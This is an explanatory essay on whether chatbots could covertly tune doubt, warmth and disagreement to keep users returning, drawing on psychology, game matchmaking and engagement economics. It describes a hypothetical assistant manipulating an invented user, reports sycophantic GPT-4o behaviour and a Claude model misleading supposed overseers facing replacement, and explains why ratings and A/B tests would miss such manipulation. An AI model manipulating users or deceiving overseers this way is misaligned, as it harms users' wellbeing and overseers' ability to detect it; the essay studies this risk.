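# Whether AI systems could keep users content by managing uncertainty and conflict, and how this could be detected

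## What is the worry?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to typed or spoken messages. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Companion chatbots, which offer an ongoing personal relationship, have tens of millions more. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a survey in which around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and notes that many users seek emotional support from them.

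Companies that run chatbots want people to come back, and they can achieve this honestly, for example by making the chatbot useful. The worry is that a system with a great deal of information about human psychology might instead learn how much doubt, suspense, disagreement and reassurance keeps a particular person satisfied. It could then supply that amount because it works, whether or not the facts justify it, and the person would feel well served throughout.

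### An evening assistant

Ruth, an invented user, talks for half an hour most evenings to an assistant that remembers earlier sessions. She is writing short stories, and she is on bad terms with her sister over who looks after their father. After some months, the record of her visits shows a few patterns. She stayed away for three or four days when the assistant told her flatly that a story was finished, but came back the next night with a new ending when it said it was unsure about the old one. Her replies got shorter when the assistant was consistently warm, and her longest sessions came when it was slightly cool one evening and warm the next. She enjoyed arguing about a plot as long as the assistant gave in eventually, but she disliked hearing that her sister might have a point, and twice closed the app when it came up.

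Now suppose the assistant's replies to Ruth come to follow these patterns. It is hesitant when discussing her stories but certain when discussing her sister. It is occasionally cool towards her, and it starts arguments about plots and loses them. Ruth comes back five nights a week and would recommend the assistant to anyone.

No single sentence in this has to be false, since the ending of the story may really be doubtful. The problem is how the assistant chooses its tone. Let *h* be everything on record about Ruth and *s* be the style of a reply, meaning how sure it sounds, how warm it is, and how much it disagrees. A straightforward assistant sets its confidence by how likely it is to be right, and its disagreement by how far the evidence goes against her. The assistant we are worried about picks the *s* that maximizes *P*(return | *h*, *s*), the probability that she comes back given that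 record and that style. The two rules often produce the same reply, but they differ when the evidence changes and Ruth's habits do not. For example, it might turn out that her sister has been paying their father's bills all along, and the assistant would go on siding with Ruth as firmly as before.

A process that tries variations and keeps the ones after which Ruth returns would produce the same behavior, even without deep insight into her.

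### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of conflict

When Ruth opens the app, she does not know whether the assistant will praise tonight's story. This uncertainty about what comes next makes the praise a variable reward, meaning one that arrives at unpredictable times or after an unpredictable number of attempts. When the assistant says it is in two minds, it is instead expressing how sure it is. Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. An assistant that attaches a percentage to every answer expresses plenty of doubt without creating suspense. Ruth can also be kept guessing by an assistant that sounds certain every night, if she cannot predict whether it will like the story.

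They also call for different checks. Stated doubt can be checked against calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. If an assistant says "possibly" about things it gets right 99 times in 100, it is expressing more doubt than its accuracy warrants. The timing of praise can't be checked this way, because nobody knows when an assistant should give it.

Ruth's conflicts can likewise be with the assistant, as over the plots, or with someone else, such as her sister. An assistant that argues with a user risks annoying her immediately. Her quarrel with someone else doesn't carry that risk, gives her something new to discuss every evening, and may leave fewer people competing for her time. Conversations do sometimes follow this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made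 by the AI company Anthropic. In some, Claude declared people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including how many hours to wait before sending them, and the user kept returning for the next line. Severe cases of any of the kinds they looked for made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The hypothesis adds that an assistant would write such things in order to bring people back, and the study contains no sign that Claude did so for that reason.

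### Why not simply agree?

Constant agreement is the simpler strategy. The system doesn't need to remember or understand the person, and for some people agreement is clearly enough. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, an unusually agreeable model, in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still talked to it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was perhaps 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

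Other users notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own posts about flattery, describes people who stopped talking to AI about anything emotional after noticing it. Many suspected a business motive. Agreement also loses its value when a listener approves of everything, because the approval conveys no information. If the assistant has criticised two of Ruth's stories, she can learn something from its praise for the third. This is the case for friction, and it explains why a system with a good record of a person might keep her content better than a flatterer would. The system could disagree where she enjoys it and avoid disagreeing where she does not.

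How much knowing the user would add is less clear. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants were about equally satisfied with an affirmative model and a critical one (average scores of 3.43 and 3.54). People with an affirmative opinion tended to like the affirmative model better, and people with a critical opinion the critical one, though the correlations were small (0.22 and 0.14 in absolute value). This suggests that knowing a user's opinion helps a model satisfy them. But participants still preferred a model that agreed with them, so the experiment doesn't show whether friction would help too.

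### How a chatbot is built

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. It can then continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a quarrel.

Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A common way to score that last quality is with a preference model, a second model trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they favour. Sharma and colleagues point out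 that most of the data for such models captures people's short-term preferences.

AI systems can also remember users across conversations. ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user since April 2024, and a year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 version that combines many conversations into a record of the user's preferences and plans, which it updates over time. Users can read and correct a summary. The company's examples are harmless, such as a vegetarian's dinners and a photographer's camera. Ruth's assistant would need the same kind of memory, plus data on when she visits.

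Product experiments come last. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. It then considers these results when deciding whether to launch.

### Where the aim could come from

An AI system might pursue return visits because a company designed it to, because training rewarded it for doing so, or because the model has a goal of its own. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, give the closest published statement of the general idea. They call it "social reward hacking": an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, earning short-term rewards such as longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. They think this could result from corporate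 design or arise by accident in training, and that it may be worst when nobody intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate manipulator.

Design is the easiest of these to picture. Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika, a companion chatbot, asking how anyone could fail to love something that is "always there for you, that never criticises you". According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success at OpenAI. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not judge success by time spent, and that it tracks whether people come back as a sign that the product is useful. That is a fair reason, since useful products do bring people back, and tracking return rates is weak evidence that a company wants to hook them. But the return rate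 would also rise in Ruth's case.

Training can produce this behaviour without any such wish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, although the company's written principles for the model explicitly discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. But users usually give a thumbs-up to what pleases them immediately, which favours plain agreement. Some part of the process would have to register return visits to produce the subtler pattern, in which a model's coolness one evening brings the user back the next. A/B tests that count usage can do that, at least when the company is choosing between whole versions of a model.

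The most speculative source is a goal of the model's own. A model that pursued some end, such as staying in service, would have a reason to cultivate a loyal user who could help it reach that end. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which researchers had told an earlier Claude model to defend its goal at all costs. When it saw messages implying that it would be replaced, it misled the people it took for its managers. But the researchers gave it the goal, and it misled supposed overseers rather than users, so the exchange is only weak evidence that a chatbot would cultivate Ruth for reasons of its own.

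The international reviewers take the unintended route seriously. They define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. Most of their chapter on manipulation concerns fraudsters and propagandists, but they also write that products optimised for engagement (how much and how long people use them) can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. They add that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users.

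Bengio and colleagues describe dependence as a pattern of intense need and craving, submission and self-deception. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly a million of the 700 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Signs of attachment don't necessarily mean harm, and studies of companion chatbots conflict. Some link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that the chatbots relieve loneliness or have no effect. The reviewers found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, but they also warn that it is hard to detect, so the shortage of evidence is less reassuring.

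### Why the usual alarms might not go off

A company usually learns that a product is bad for people when they complain, give it low ratings or leave. If the strategy works, Ruth does none of these things.

The April 2025 update showed how this can happen even with crude flattery. By OpenAI's account, its automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Only some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company relied on the favorable test results, launched the update, and began to withdraw it three days later. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when the tests showed that users kept coming back. One of the first signs of trouble that spring had looked like praise.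 According to the Times article reprinted in The Star (2025), OpenAI's leaders received a run of emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

More specifically, ratings can miss harms that users haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, even where the user had visibly taken on a false belief. The share fell well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its judgements, and these users often expressed regret. People who rate conversations are not a random sample, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because people who hold a false belief think it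 is true and so would not mark a conversation down for it.

Ruth has noticed nothing. An A/B test comparing her assistant with a more straightforward one would favour hers on both ratings and return visits. The April update made the model more flattering with everyone, so a tester could hope to notice the problem in an ordinary conversation. But an assistant that adjusts the doubt and disagreement it expresses to suit each person would also adjust them to suit the tester.

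## Do uncertainty and conflict keep people coming back?

The strategy in Ruth's case has to bring her back and leave her content, because a user who keeps coming back unhappy will sooner or later complain. Psychologists have studied persistence and pleasure for decades, but rarely in the same experiment, so readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### Rewards at unpredictable times

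The oldest evidence comes from experiments on pigeons. For *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the American psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a box with a disc to peck and varied the rule for when pecking produced grain. When food came after every fiftieth peck, for example, the pigeons tended to pause after eating. When it came after fifty pecks on average, but sometimes after five and sometimes after two hundred, the pauses mostly disappeared and the pigeons pecked fast and steadily. Slot machines also pay out after an unpredictable number of plays.

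If the experimenter then stops the food, an animal that used to get it only now and then usually keeps going much longer than one that got it every time. One explanation is that the animal can't tell that anything has changed. If each peck produces food with probability *p*, a run of *n* pecks without food has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1, a single failure proves that the rule has changed. When *p* is 1/10, it takes 29 failures in a row for the run to be less than 5% likely under the old rule, and when *p* is 1/100, it takes 299. A bird that had always received food on exactly every tenth peck could in principle notice the change as soon as a tenth peck failed, which is why unpredictability can add to the effect of scarcity. Another explanation is that the animal has learned that disappointment often comes just before food, so it keeps going. The size of the effect also depends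 on how persistence is measured. The psychologist John Nevin argued in 1988 that when each animal is compared with its own earlier rate of responding, frequent rewards can make behaviour harder to disrupt.

This is evidence only of persistence. As far as anyone can tell, a pigeon doesn't enjoy pecking 299 times without a reward. The experiments also don't show that animals prefer scarce rewards. When Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two discs to choose from in 1961, they divided their pecks roughly in proportion to the food each disc produced. By analogy, Ruth might put up with many evenings of cool responses from an assistant that sometimes praises her stories. But she might also switch to one that praises them every night, which she can install in a minute.

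Designers have still borrowed from this work. In *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) describe "growth hackers" who use behaviourist techniques to attract and keep users of digital platforms, and A/B tests that tune the platforms to increase engagement. Lawmakers have responded with bans on variable rewards, which are discussed in the section on manipulation.

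### When not knowing feels good

Some experiments have found that a little uncertainty can prolong a good mood. In *The pleasures of uncertainty*, Wilson and colleagues (2005) gave people an unexpected dollar coin attached to a card whose text was either easy or hard to understand. In another of their studies, participants watched an uplifting film based on a true story and then read two accounts of what happened to the main character afterwards. Only some were told which account was true. In all three settings the researchers tested, people who remained uncertain reported good moods for longer.

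The proposed reason is that people get used to a good event by explaining it, so they take longer to get used to it if they can't finish the explanation. *How to Feel More Pleasure* (Dean, 2008) points out that explaining events also helps people recover from upsetting ones. The studies measured pleasure, but not whether participants came back for more.

When Wilson and colleagues described the situations to other people, most wanted to be in the certain condition, and they tended to predict that it would put them in a better mood. Users choosing between two versions of an assistant might therefore reject the one that would please them longer. *Consumer Psychology of Mysterious Consumption* (2024), a review of research on products such as mystery boxes, finds that consumers generally favour certainty but cites a 2020 study in which they expected more enjoyment from uncertain prospects.

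The effect of uncertainty depends heavily on what the uncertainty is about. *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions* (Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert, 2009) reports experiments in which students read short lines aloud while watching five-minute film clips. Some lines expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure what's happening", and others expressed certainty, such as "I see what's happening". Everyone in a comparison saw the same clip, so only the feeling of uncertainty could differ. The uncertain lines made pleasant clips more pleasant and unpleasant clips more unpleasant, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the two tests with an unpleasant clip. In the last of the four experiments, 31 students spoke both kinds of line during different pleasant clips. They rated their positive feelings at 7.00 out of 9 with the uncertain lines and 6.43 with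 the certain ones, and greater curiosity accounted for the difference. The samples were small, but the pattern fits Ruth's assistant surprisingly well, since it is hesitant only about the subject she enjoys.

The most direct test of whether curiosity and happiness go together found that they did not. van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, showed people a picture of a vase with 20 red and blue marbles. Each colour stood for a sum between 10 and 90 cents, which the participant would win (or, in other rounds, lose) if the computer drew a marble of that colour. The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the outcome:

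variance = Σ *pᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *m*)²

Here *xᵢ* is the payout for a colour, *pᵢ* is the chance of drawing it, and *m* is the average payout. With ten marbles of each colour, one colour worth 10 cents and the other 90, the variance is 1,600. If the colours are worth 40 and 60 cents, the variance is only 100, though the average payout is still 50 cents.

One group of 34 people rated how happy they were that each lottery would be played, and another group of 34 rated how curious they were about the result. Curiosity clearly rose with uncertainty, by between 0.27 and 0.43 standard deviations for each standard deviation of uncertainty. Happiness fell, though by at most 0.04. When gains and losses were analysed separately, the fall was clear for losses but not for gains. So uncertainty made people more curious without making them happier. The urge to seek something (wanting) can increase without an increase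 in the pleasure it gives (liking), and the section on dependence describes a trial that measured both. A lottery for a few cents is very different from an evening's conversation, and the participants rated their curiosity without having to act on it. Still, a company that saw only how often curious users returned could not tell from this whether they enjoyed the wait.

*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) reviews other conflicting results. In one study, people who had really won a prize felt better when they did not yet know which prize it was. In another, people who only imagined winning either a CD or a dinner for two felt less pleasure if they had to imagine not knowing which. Anderson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty leads people to picture what might happen, and that they feel better or worse depending on what they picture.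 Since people tend to give more weight to bad possibilities, uncertainty is usually unpleasant, but it can be enjoyable when little is at stake, as in a mystery novel.

Anderson and colleagues also suggest that small amounts of uncertainty may strengthen feelings while large amounts dull them. Nobody had tested this properly, because the experiments changed how much people knew without measuring how unsure they felt. People also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. If both points are right, a system would gain something by adjusting the amount of uncertainty to each person instead of giving everyone the same amount. The more recent review *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior* (2026) still lists longer-lasting pleasure and stronger reactions to good events among the effects of uncertainty. It also reports that the kind of curiosity that seeks relief from not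 knowing is linked to a focus on negative possibilities.

### Not knowing whether one is liked

The closest laboratory evidence on suspense like Ruth's, over whether the assistant will be warm, comes from research on romantic attraction. Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010), in *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*, told 47 women at the University of Virginia that male students elsewhere had looked at their Facebook profiles and rated how well they would get along. Each woman then saw the profiles of four of these men, all of them invented. The researchers told some women that these were the four who had liked them best, others that the four had given them average ratings, and the rest that it could be either.

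The uncertain women were the most attracted to the men, averaging 0.57 on a combined scale, against 0.12 for the women who knew that the men liked them best and −0.62 for those who knew the men had given them average ratings. They also reported thinking about the men more often than the women who were sure of being liked best. Their mood at the first measurement averaged 16.6 out of 21, against 16.1 for the women who were sure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Uncertainty therefore increased interest without lowering average mood.

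This is limited evidence for a theory of how to hold people's attention. Each group had about 16 women, and the difference in attraction between the uncertain women and those who were sure was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The women saw each man once, on a page, and never spoke to him. Whitchurch and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect would last once two people had met.

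Later studies have not settled the matter. *Further Exploring the Relation Between Uncertainty and Attraction* (Montoya, Faiella and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies. In the first, people liked others more when they were certain of the others' interest. In the second, uncertainty produced more attraction than a control condition did, and a desire to reduce the uncertainty explained the increase. Here again, people seem to have wanted to resolve the uncertainty more than they enjoyed it.

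The contrary evidence is stronger in studies where people talk to each other. *Does uncertainty about a partner's romantic interest spice up relationships?* (Birnbaum, 2018) describes six studies, four of which used live online chats with a stranger secretly working for the researchers. In the first, participants were told at the end of the chat whether the stranger had left them a last message. Those without a message found the stranger less desirable and were less interested in future contact. In the second, people who were unsure of the stranger's interest found the stranger less desirable, which in turn predicted less effort to meet again. The last study followed couples for 42 days and found less sexual desire where partners felt less sure of the relationship.

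These chats resemble chatbot use more than looking at profiles does, and wanting further contact is closer to a return visit than rating someone's attractiveness is. The chat results go against the hypothesis. But the two sets of experiments created different doubts. The women looking at profiles knew that the men thought they were at least average. In the chats, the missing message could mean that the stranger had no interest at all, so participants faced a hint of rejection as well as uncertainty.

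In the third of Birnbaum's studies, the stranger signed off either neutrally or by adding "you were a nice distraction to a dull day". The stranger then either agreed to do another task with the participant or declined because of a class, which left the real reason for refusing unclear. The ambiguous refusal made the stranger less desirable after the neutral sign-off, but made no difference after the friendly one. This suggests that an occasional cool evening from an assistant might not put off a user who already feels liked, but it gives no reason to think that the coolness would bring her back.

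### Approval after criticism

Ruth's assistant also criticises her work and later approves of it. Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder's *Gain and Loss of Esteem as Determinants of Interpersonal Attractiveness* (1965) is the best-known study of that sequence. In the experiment, 80 female students each had a series of short conversations with another woman, who was working for the experimenters. After each conversation, the student overheard the woman say what she thought of her. Some students heard only favourable opinions, and others heard only unfavourable ones. For the rest, the opinions changed from unfavourable to favourable or from favourable to unfavourable.

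At the end, the students rated how much they liked the woman from −10 to +10. Those who heard criticism turn into praise liked her most, at 7.67 on average, compared with 6.42 for those who heard only praise. Students who heard only criticism gave her 2.52, and those who heard praise turn into criticism gave her 0.87. Late approval may have relieved the hurt of the earlier criticism. The woman may also have seemed more discerning, so that students learned more from her praise, which is the argument for friction made earlier with Ruth's three stories. Later attempts to replicate the advantage of late approval over constant praise had mixed results.

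The study measured liking, not mood or whether the students came back. Students in the condition that produced the most liking had first heard several unflattering verdicts, and nobody measured how they felt over the whole session. The effect would also be hard to use night after night. To repeat it, an assistant would have to return to criticism after praise each time, and that order produced the lowest liking of all.

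Aronson and Linder also studied only one sort of conflict, criticism of a person. They did not look at arguments that a user enjoys and wins, like Ruth's over her plots, or at quarrels with a third person, like the one with her sister, so their result can't support either of those parts of the hypothesis.

### Choosing opponents to keep players

Video games provide more data and a worked-out method for using it. In online games where players compete directly, software decides who plays whom. Most systems pair people of similar skill, assuming that everyone prefers a fair contest. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed pairing people so that as few as possible would stop playing. The name stands for "engagement optimized matchmaking", and the paper was written by researchers at the games company Electronic Arts and two universities.

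They collected 36.9 million one-against-one matches that 1.68 million players had played in the first half of 2016. The paper also gives examples of churn, here the share of players who did not play again within seven days, according to the results of their last three matches:

| Last three results (W = win, D = draw, L = loss) | Players who stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
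| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

Two losses followed by a win kept more players than three wins did. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which resembles the late approval in Aronson and Linder's study. The most recent match seems to matter most, since every sequence in the table that ends in a loss has churn of at least 4.6%.

The method works in three steps. A skill model first estimates the chance of each result if two players meet. A second model then predicts how likely each player is to quit after each result, given that player's recent history. For players A and B the cost of a pairing is

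cost(A, B) = Σ *P*(result) × [*P*(A quits | A's history, result) + *P*(B quits | B's history, result)]

where the sum runs over a win for A, a win for B and a draw. Finally, an algorithm divides everyone who is waiting into the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

Suppose A has lost two matches in a row and B has won two. If A wins their next match, the churn risk is 2.7% for A and 4.9% for B, a total of 7.6%. If B wins, the risks are 5.1% and 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. The software would therefore give A an opponent A can probably beat, even though the match would be less fair. It could do this without being programmed with a theory of suspense. Chen and colleagues also show that fair matches can be the worst choice for keeping players. If quitting depended only on the next result, matching players of equal skill would lose the fewest players when two draws made fewer quit than a win and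 a loss together, and the most when two draws made more quit.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation. They drew pools of 100 to 500 players with realistic histories, paired them, and used the models to determine who won and who quit. Quitting now meant playing no match for eight hours. About half of the players did this in every round, so much of it was probably people going to bed. In the four larger pools, the new method kept on average about 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. In a pool of 500, that was 261.2 players compared with 259.2.

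In the smallest pool, matching by skill kept more players than Chen and colleagues' method did, 52.5 against 51.9. They leave this pool out of their average, and including it lowers the gain to roughly 0.3%. They suggest that chance plays a larger part in a small pool. The result is still odd, because the simulation used the same model of quitting that the method used to minimise quitting, so the method should come out ahead on average in a pool of any size.

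The total room for improvement was also small. In the pool of 500, a deliberately bad matchmaker that chose the pairings with the highest predicted churn lost only three more players per round than the best one. The researchers calculate that a 0.7% gain would compound to 15% over 20 rounds, but they drew new players for each round instead of following the same players from match to match.

Chen and colleagues report no trial with live players, and they leave practical limits such as network connections and friend lists to future work. In 2021 Electronic Arts denied using a related technique, which adjusts a game's difficulty to hold a player's interest, in the Ultimate Team modes of its sports games. That denial didn't cover matchmaking, so it doesn't settle whether the company ever used the matchmaking technique. The paper shows that researchers at a large company designed such a system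 in detail, but not whether it was ever used to match players.

### From games to conversation

Chen and colleagues say that their framework could apply outside games, for example to friend suggestions on social networks and one-to-one tutoring. They also note that a company could replace churn with another target, such as playing time or spending. Much of the method would transfer to a chatbot. Ruth's past visits would replace a player's recent results, and the style of a reply would replace the opponent. The system would then choose the style with the lowest predicted churn, which is the rule described earlier as maximising *P*(return | *h*, *s*). It would be less constrained than the matchmaker, because it could choose a style for Ruth without having to find her an opponent.

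That freedom also weakens the analogy. In a two-player match, one person's win is the other's loss, so the software has to share out a limited number of wins, and it makes sense to give one to a player who has just lost twice. But an assistant can approve of every story that every user writes. Friction would therefore help only if it kept people coming back more than constant approval does, and most of the churn figures don't show whether it would.

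The relevant comparison is between players who won three times in a row and players who lost twice and then won (LLW), but the groups contain different people. Those who won three times may be experts with little left to achieve, or they may like to stop while they are winning. Players in the LLW group have already shown that they will keep playing after losing. Comparing LLW with three straight losses (LLL) is fairer, because both groups kept playing after two losses, but it only shows that people are more likely to return after a win than after another loss.

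Game players have also chosen a contest and expect to lose sometimes, whereas someone who brings a family quarrel to an assistant hasn't agreed to a contest. The paper doesn't measure contentment. It treats engagement as an objective measurement of the player's experience, so a player who came back annoyed and determined to win counts the same as one who came back happy.

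## What would a system that maximises engagement tell its users, and when?

An assistant can praise Ruth repeatedly, but once it has answered her question, she has less reason to stay. Economists have worked out how a platform that earns money from attention should release information. They mostly had news feeds and video sites in mind, but the problem is the same for anything people consult before deciding.

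### A platform that earns from attention

Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, describe a user who has a decision to make and a platform that can give her information about it. She wants to decide well, but she also wants to decide soon because she has other things to do. The platform earns more when she takes in more information. It knows exactly what she wants and chooses everything she sees, but she can absorb information only at a limited rate and can leave at any moment. The platform can't fool her, because she knows how it chooses what to show her and draws the right conclusion from everything she sees.

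Their numerical example fits Ruth well enough. Suppose she must choose between two endings for a story, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. Waiting costs her 2 per unit of time. The assistant's verdict arrives at an unpredictable moment, at an average rate of *α* per unit of time, and is right with probability *p*. The limit on what she can absorb is

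*α* × [*H*(½) − *H*(*p*)] ≤ 1, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

*H* is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0.69 when the chances are even and zero when she is sure. The bracket is therefore the uncertainty that a verdict removes, and more accurate verdicts have to be rarer. Her average wait is 1/*α*, so her expected gain over guessing at once is (2*p* − 1) − 2/*α*.

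| Verdict | How often it is right | Average wait | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 73% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more accurate | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Longest wait she will accept | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.69 | −0.39 |

Hébert and Zhong give the figures in the top two rows, and the others follow from their formulas. The user would choose the 73% verdict. The platform prefers the rarer verdict, which keeps her almost four times as long, and she still waits for it because 0.02 is better than nothing.

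She also keeps waiting if no verdict comes. The verdict is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so she learns nothing about the endings from its absence. She still thinks the chances are even and still expects to wait another 0.40, so staying is worth exactly what it was at the start. The time she has already spent is gone whether she stays or leaves.

### Why the user gains nothing

The platform can do slightly better than the 91.6% verdict by making her wait until her gain disappears. Hébert and Zhong prove that this happens in general. A user will stay only if

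expected improvement in her decision ≥ cost of waiting × expected wait

To keep the user waiting as long as possible, the platform adjusts how accurate and how rare its signals are until staying is worth exactly as much to her as leaving. She then uses the platform a great deal but is no better off than if it did not exist. Because she can leave at any time, the platform cannot make her worse off than that.

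The system's best strategy is the one she would have chosen if she valued her time less. In the example, it treats her as though she valued each unit of time at 0.80 instead of 2. Hébert and Zhong point out that this distortion arises because the platform receives her attention instead of money. A platform that could charge her for its information would give her the 73% verdict, because she would pay most for that.

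A revised version of the paper (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) shows that the information a platform gives a user depends on which kind of attention it earns from. If it earns from any attention, it sends "narrow but deep" information, which goes further into the user's own question than she would have chosen. If it earns only when she attends to irrelevant material, such as advertisements, it sends exactly the information she would have picked, mixed with enough irrelevant material to cancel out what she gains from it. In Ruth's case, she would be right 73% of the time but would wait about 0.23, twice as long as necessary.

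The same mathematics describes a teacher who wants students to learn as much as possible when the students care only about passing a test. The teacher gets them to study the tested material more thoroughly than they would have chosen to. Few people would object to that, so holding someone's attention for longer than they would like is not always wrong.

### Silence, doubt and partial answers

Users in this model end up with more extreme beliefs than they would have chosen (92% sure instead of 73%). Hébert and Zhong compare this loosely to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms are said to lead people down. But the extreme beliefs are accurate, since a user who is 92% sure is right 92% of the time, so the result doesn't support the idea that maximising engagement makes people believe false things.

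The 2022 version distinguishes "decisive" signals, after which the user makes up her mind, from "suspensive" ones, which leave her less certain than she was at the start. Suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the new ending is better. The assistant could move her to 50%, then to 55%, and keep her there for a while before giving her a decisive signal. She stays because she has more to gain from the answer when she is less certain.

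This works only if she can trust the assistant not to exploit her greater need by making her wait even longer. The 2026 version shows that a platform unable to commit to its future behaviour must keep her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start, at either 40% or 60%. It can still hold her just as long by telling her nothing useful until the decisive signal comes. So in this theory, an assistant can keep her waiting by withholding the answer, without making her more uncertain.

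Partial answers can also keep a user engaged. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) studies a similar platform but puts no limit on how fast the user can learn. In one example, the user thinks a statement has a one in three chance of being true, loses 1 if she acts on the wrong belief, and loses 1/9 for each day she waits. She loses 1/3 on average if she acts at once, and the same if she waits three days for certainty, so she is just willing to wait. But on the third day the platform would have an incentive to hold the answer back again.

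The platform can remove that temptation by giving her part of the answer each day. On the first day her estimate moves to 2/9 or 7/9, on the second to 1/9 or 8/9, and on the third she learns the truth. Each evening, she would lose as much by acting on what she knows as by waiting for the rest. The platform can't take back what it has told her, so it can't profit by making her wait longer.

This schedule suits a platform for which each extra day of attention is worth less than the one before. If each extra day is worth more, the best schedule keeps the user as unsure as possible throughout, with a small constant chance of learning everything at once. She gains nothing under either schedule. Steady progress and long stretches without any would therefore both be consistent with a platform that maximises attention.

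Whether unpredictable timing helps a platform depends on whether the platform or the user is more patient. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, consider a user for whom an informed decision is worth twice as much as an uninformed one, but whose payoff shrinks by a constant proportion *δ* per unit of time. She will wait up to 0.69/*δ* for an answer at a fixed time, but an average of 1/*δ*, or 44% longer, for one at a random time. Each further hour reduces her payoff by less than the hour before, so the chance of an early answer more than makes up for an equal risk of a late one. When the platform is less patient than the user, a fixed time is better for it. Random timing works here for a different reason than in the pigeon experiments, and that reason applies to a perfectly rational user.

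### When people enjoy the wait

So far waiting has been nothing but a cost, whereas Ruth enjoys some of it. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, treat suspense as something people want for its own sake. For a yes-or-no question, let *μₜ* be the probability that someone gives to "yes" at time *t*. Then

suspense at time *t* = expected value of (*μₜ₊₁* − *μₜ*)²

People are in suspense when their beliefs are about to change a lot, and surprised when their beliefs have just changed a lot. If Ruth thinks the chances are even and will hear the full answer tonight, the suspense is 0.25. If she expects only a hint that will move her to 40% or 60%, the suspense is 0.01.

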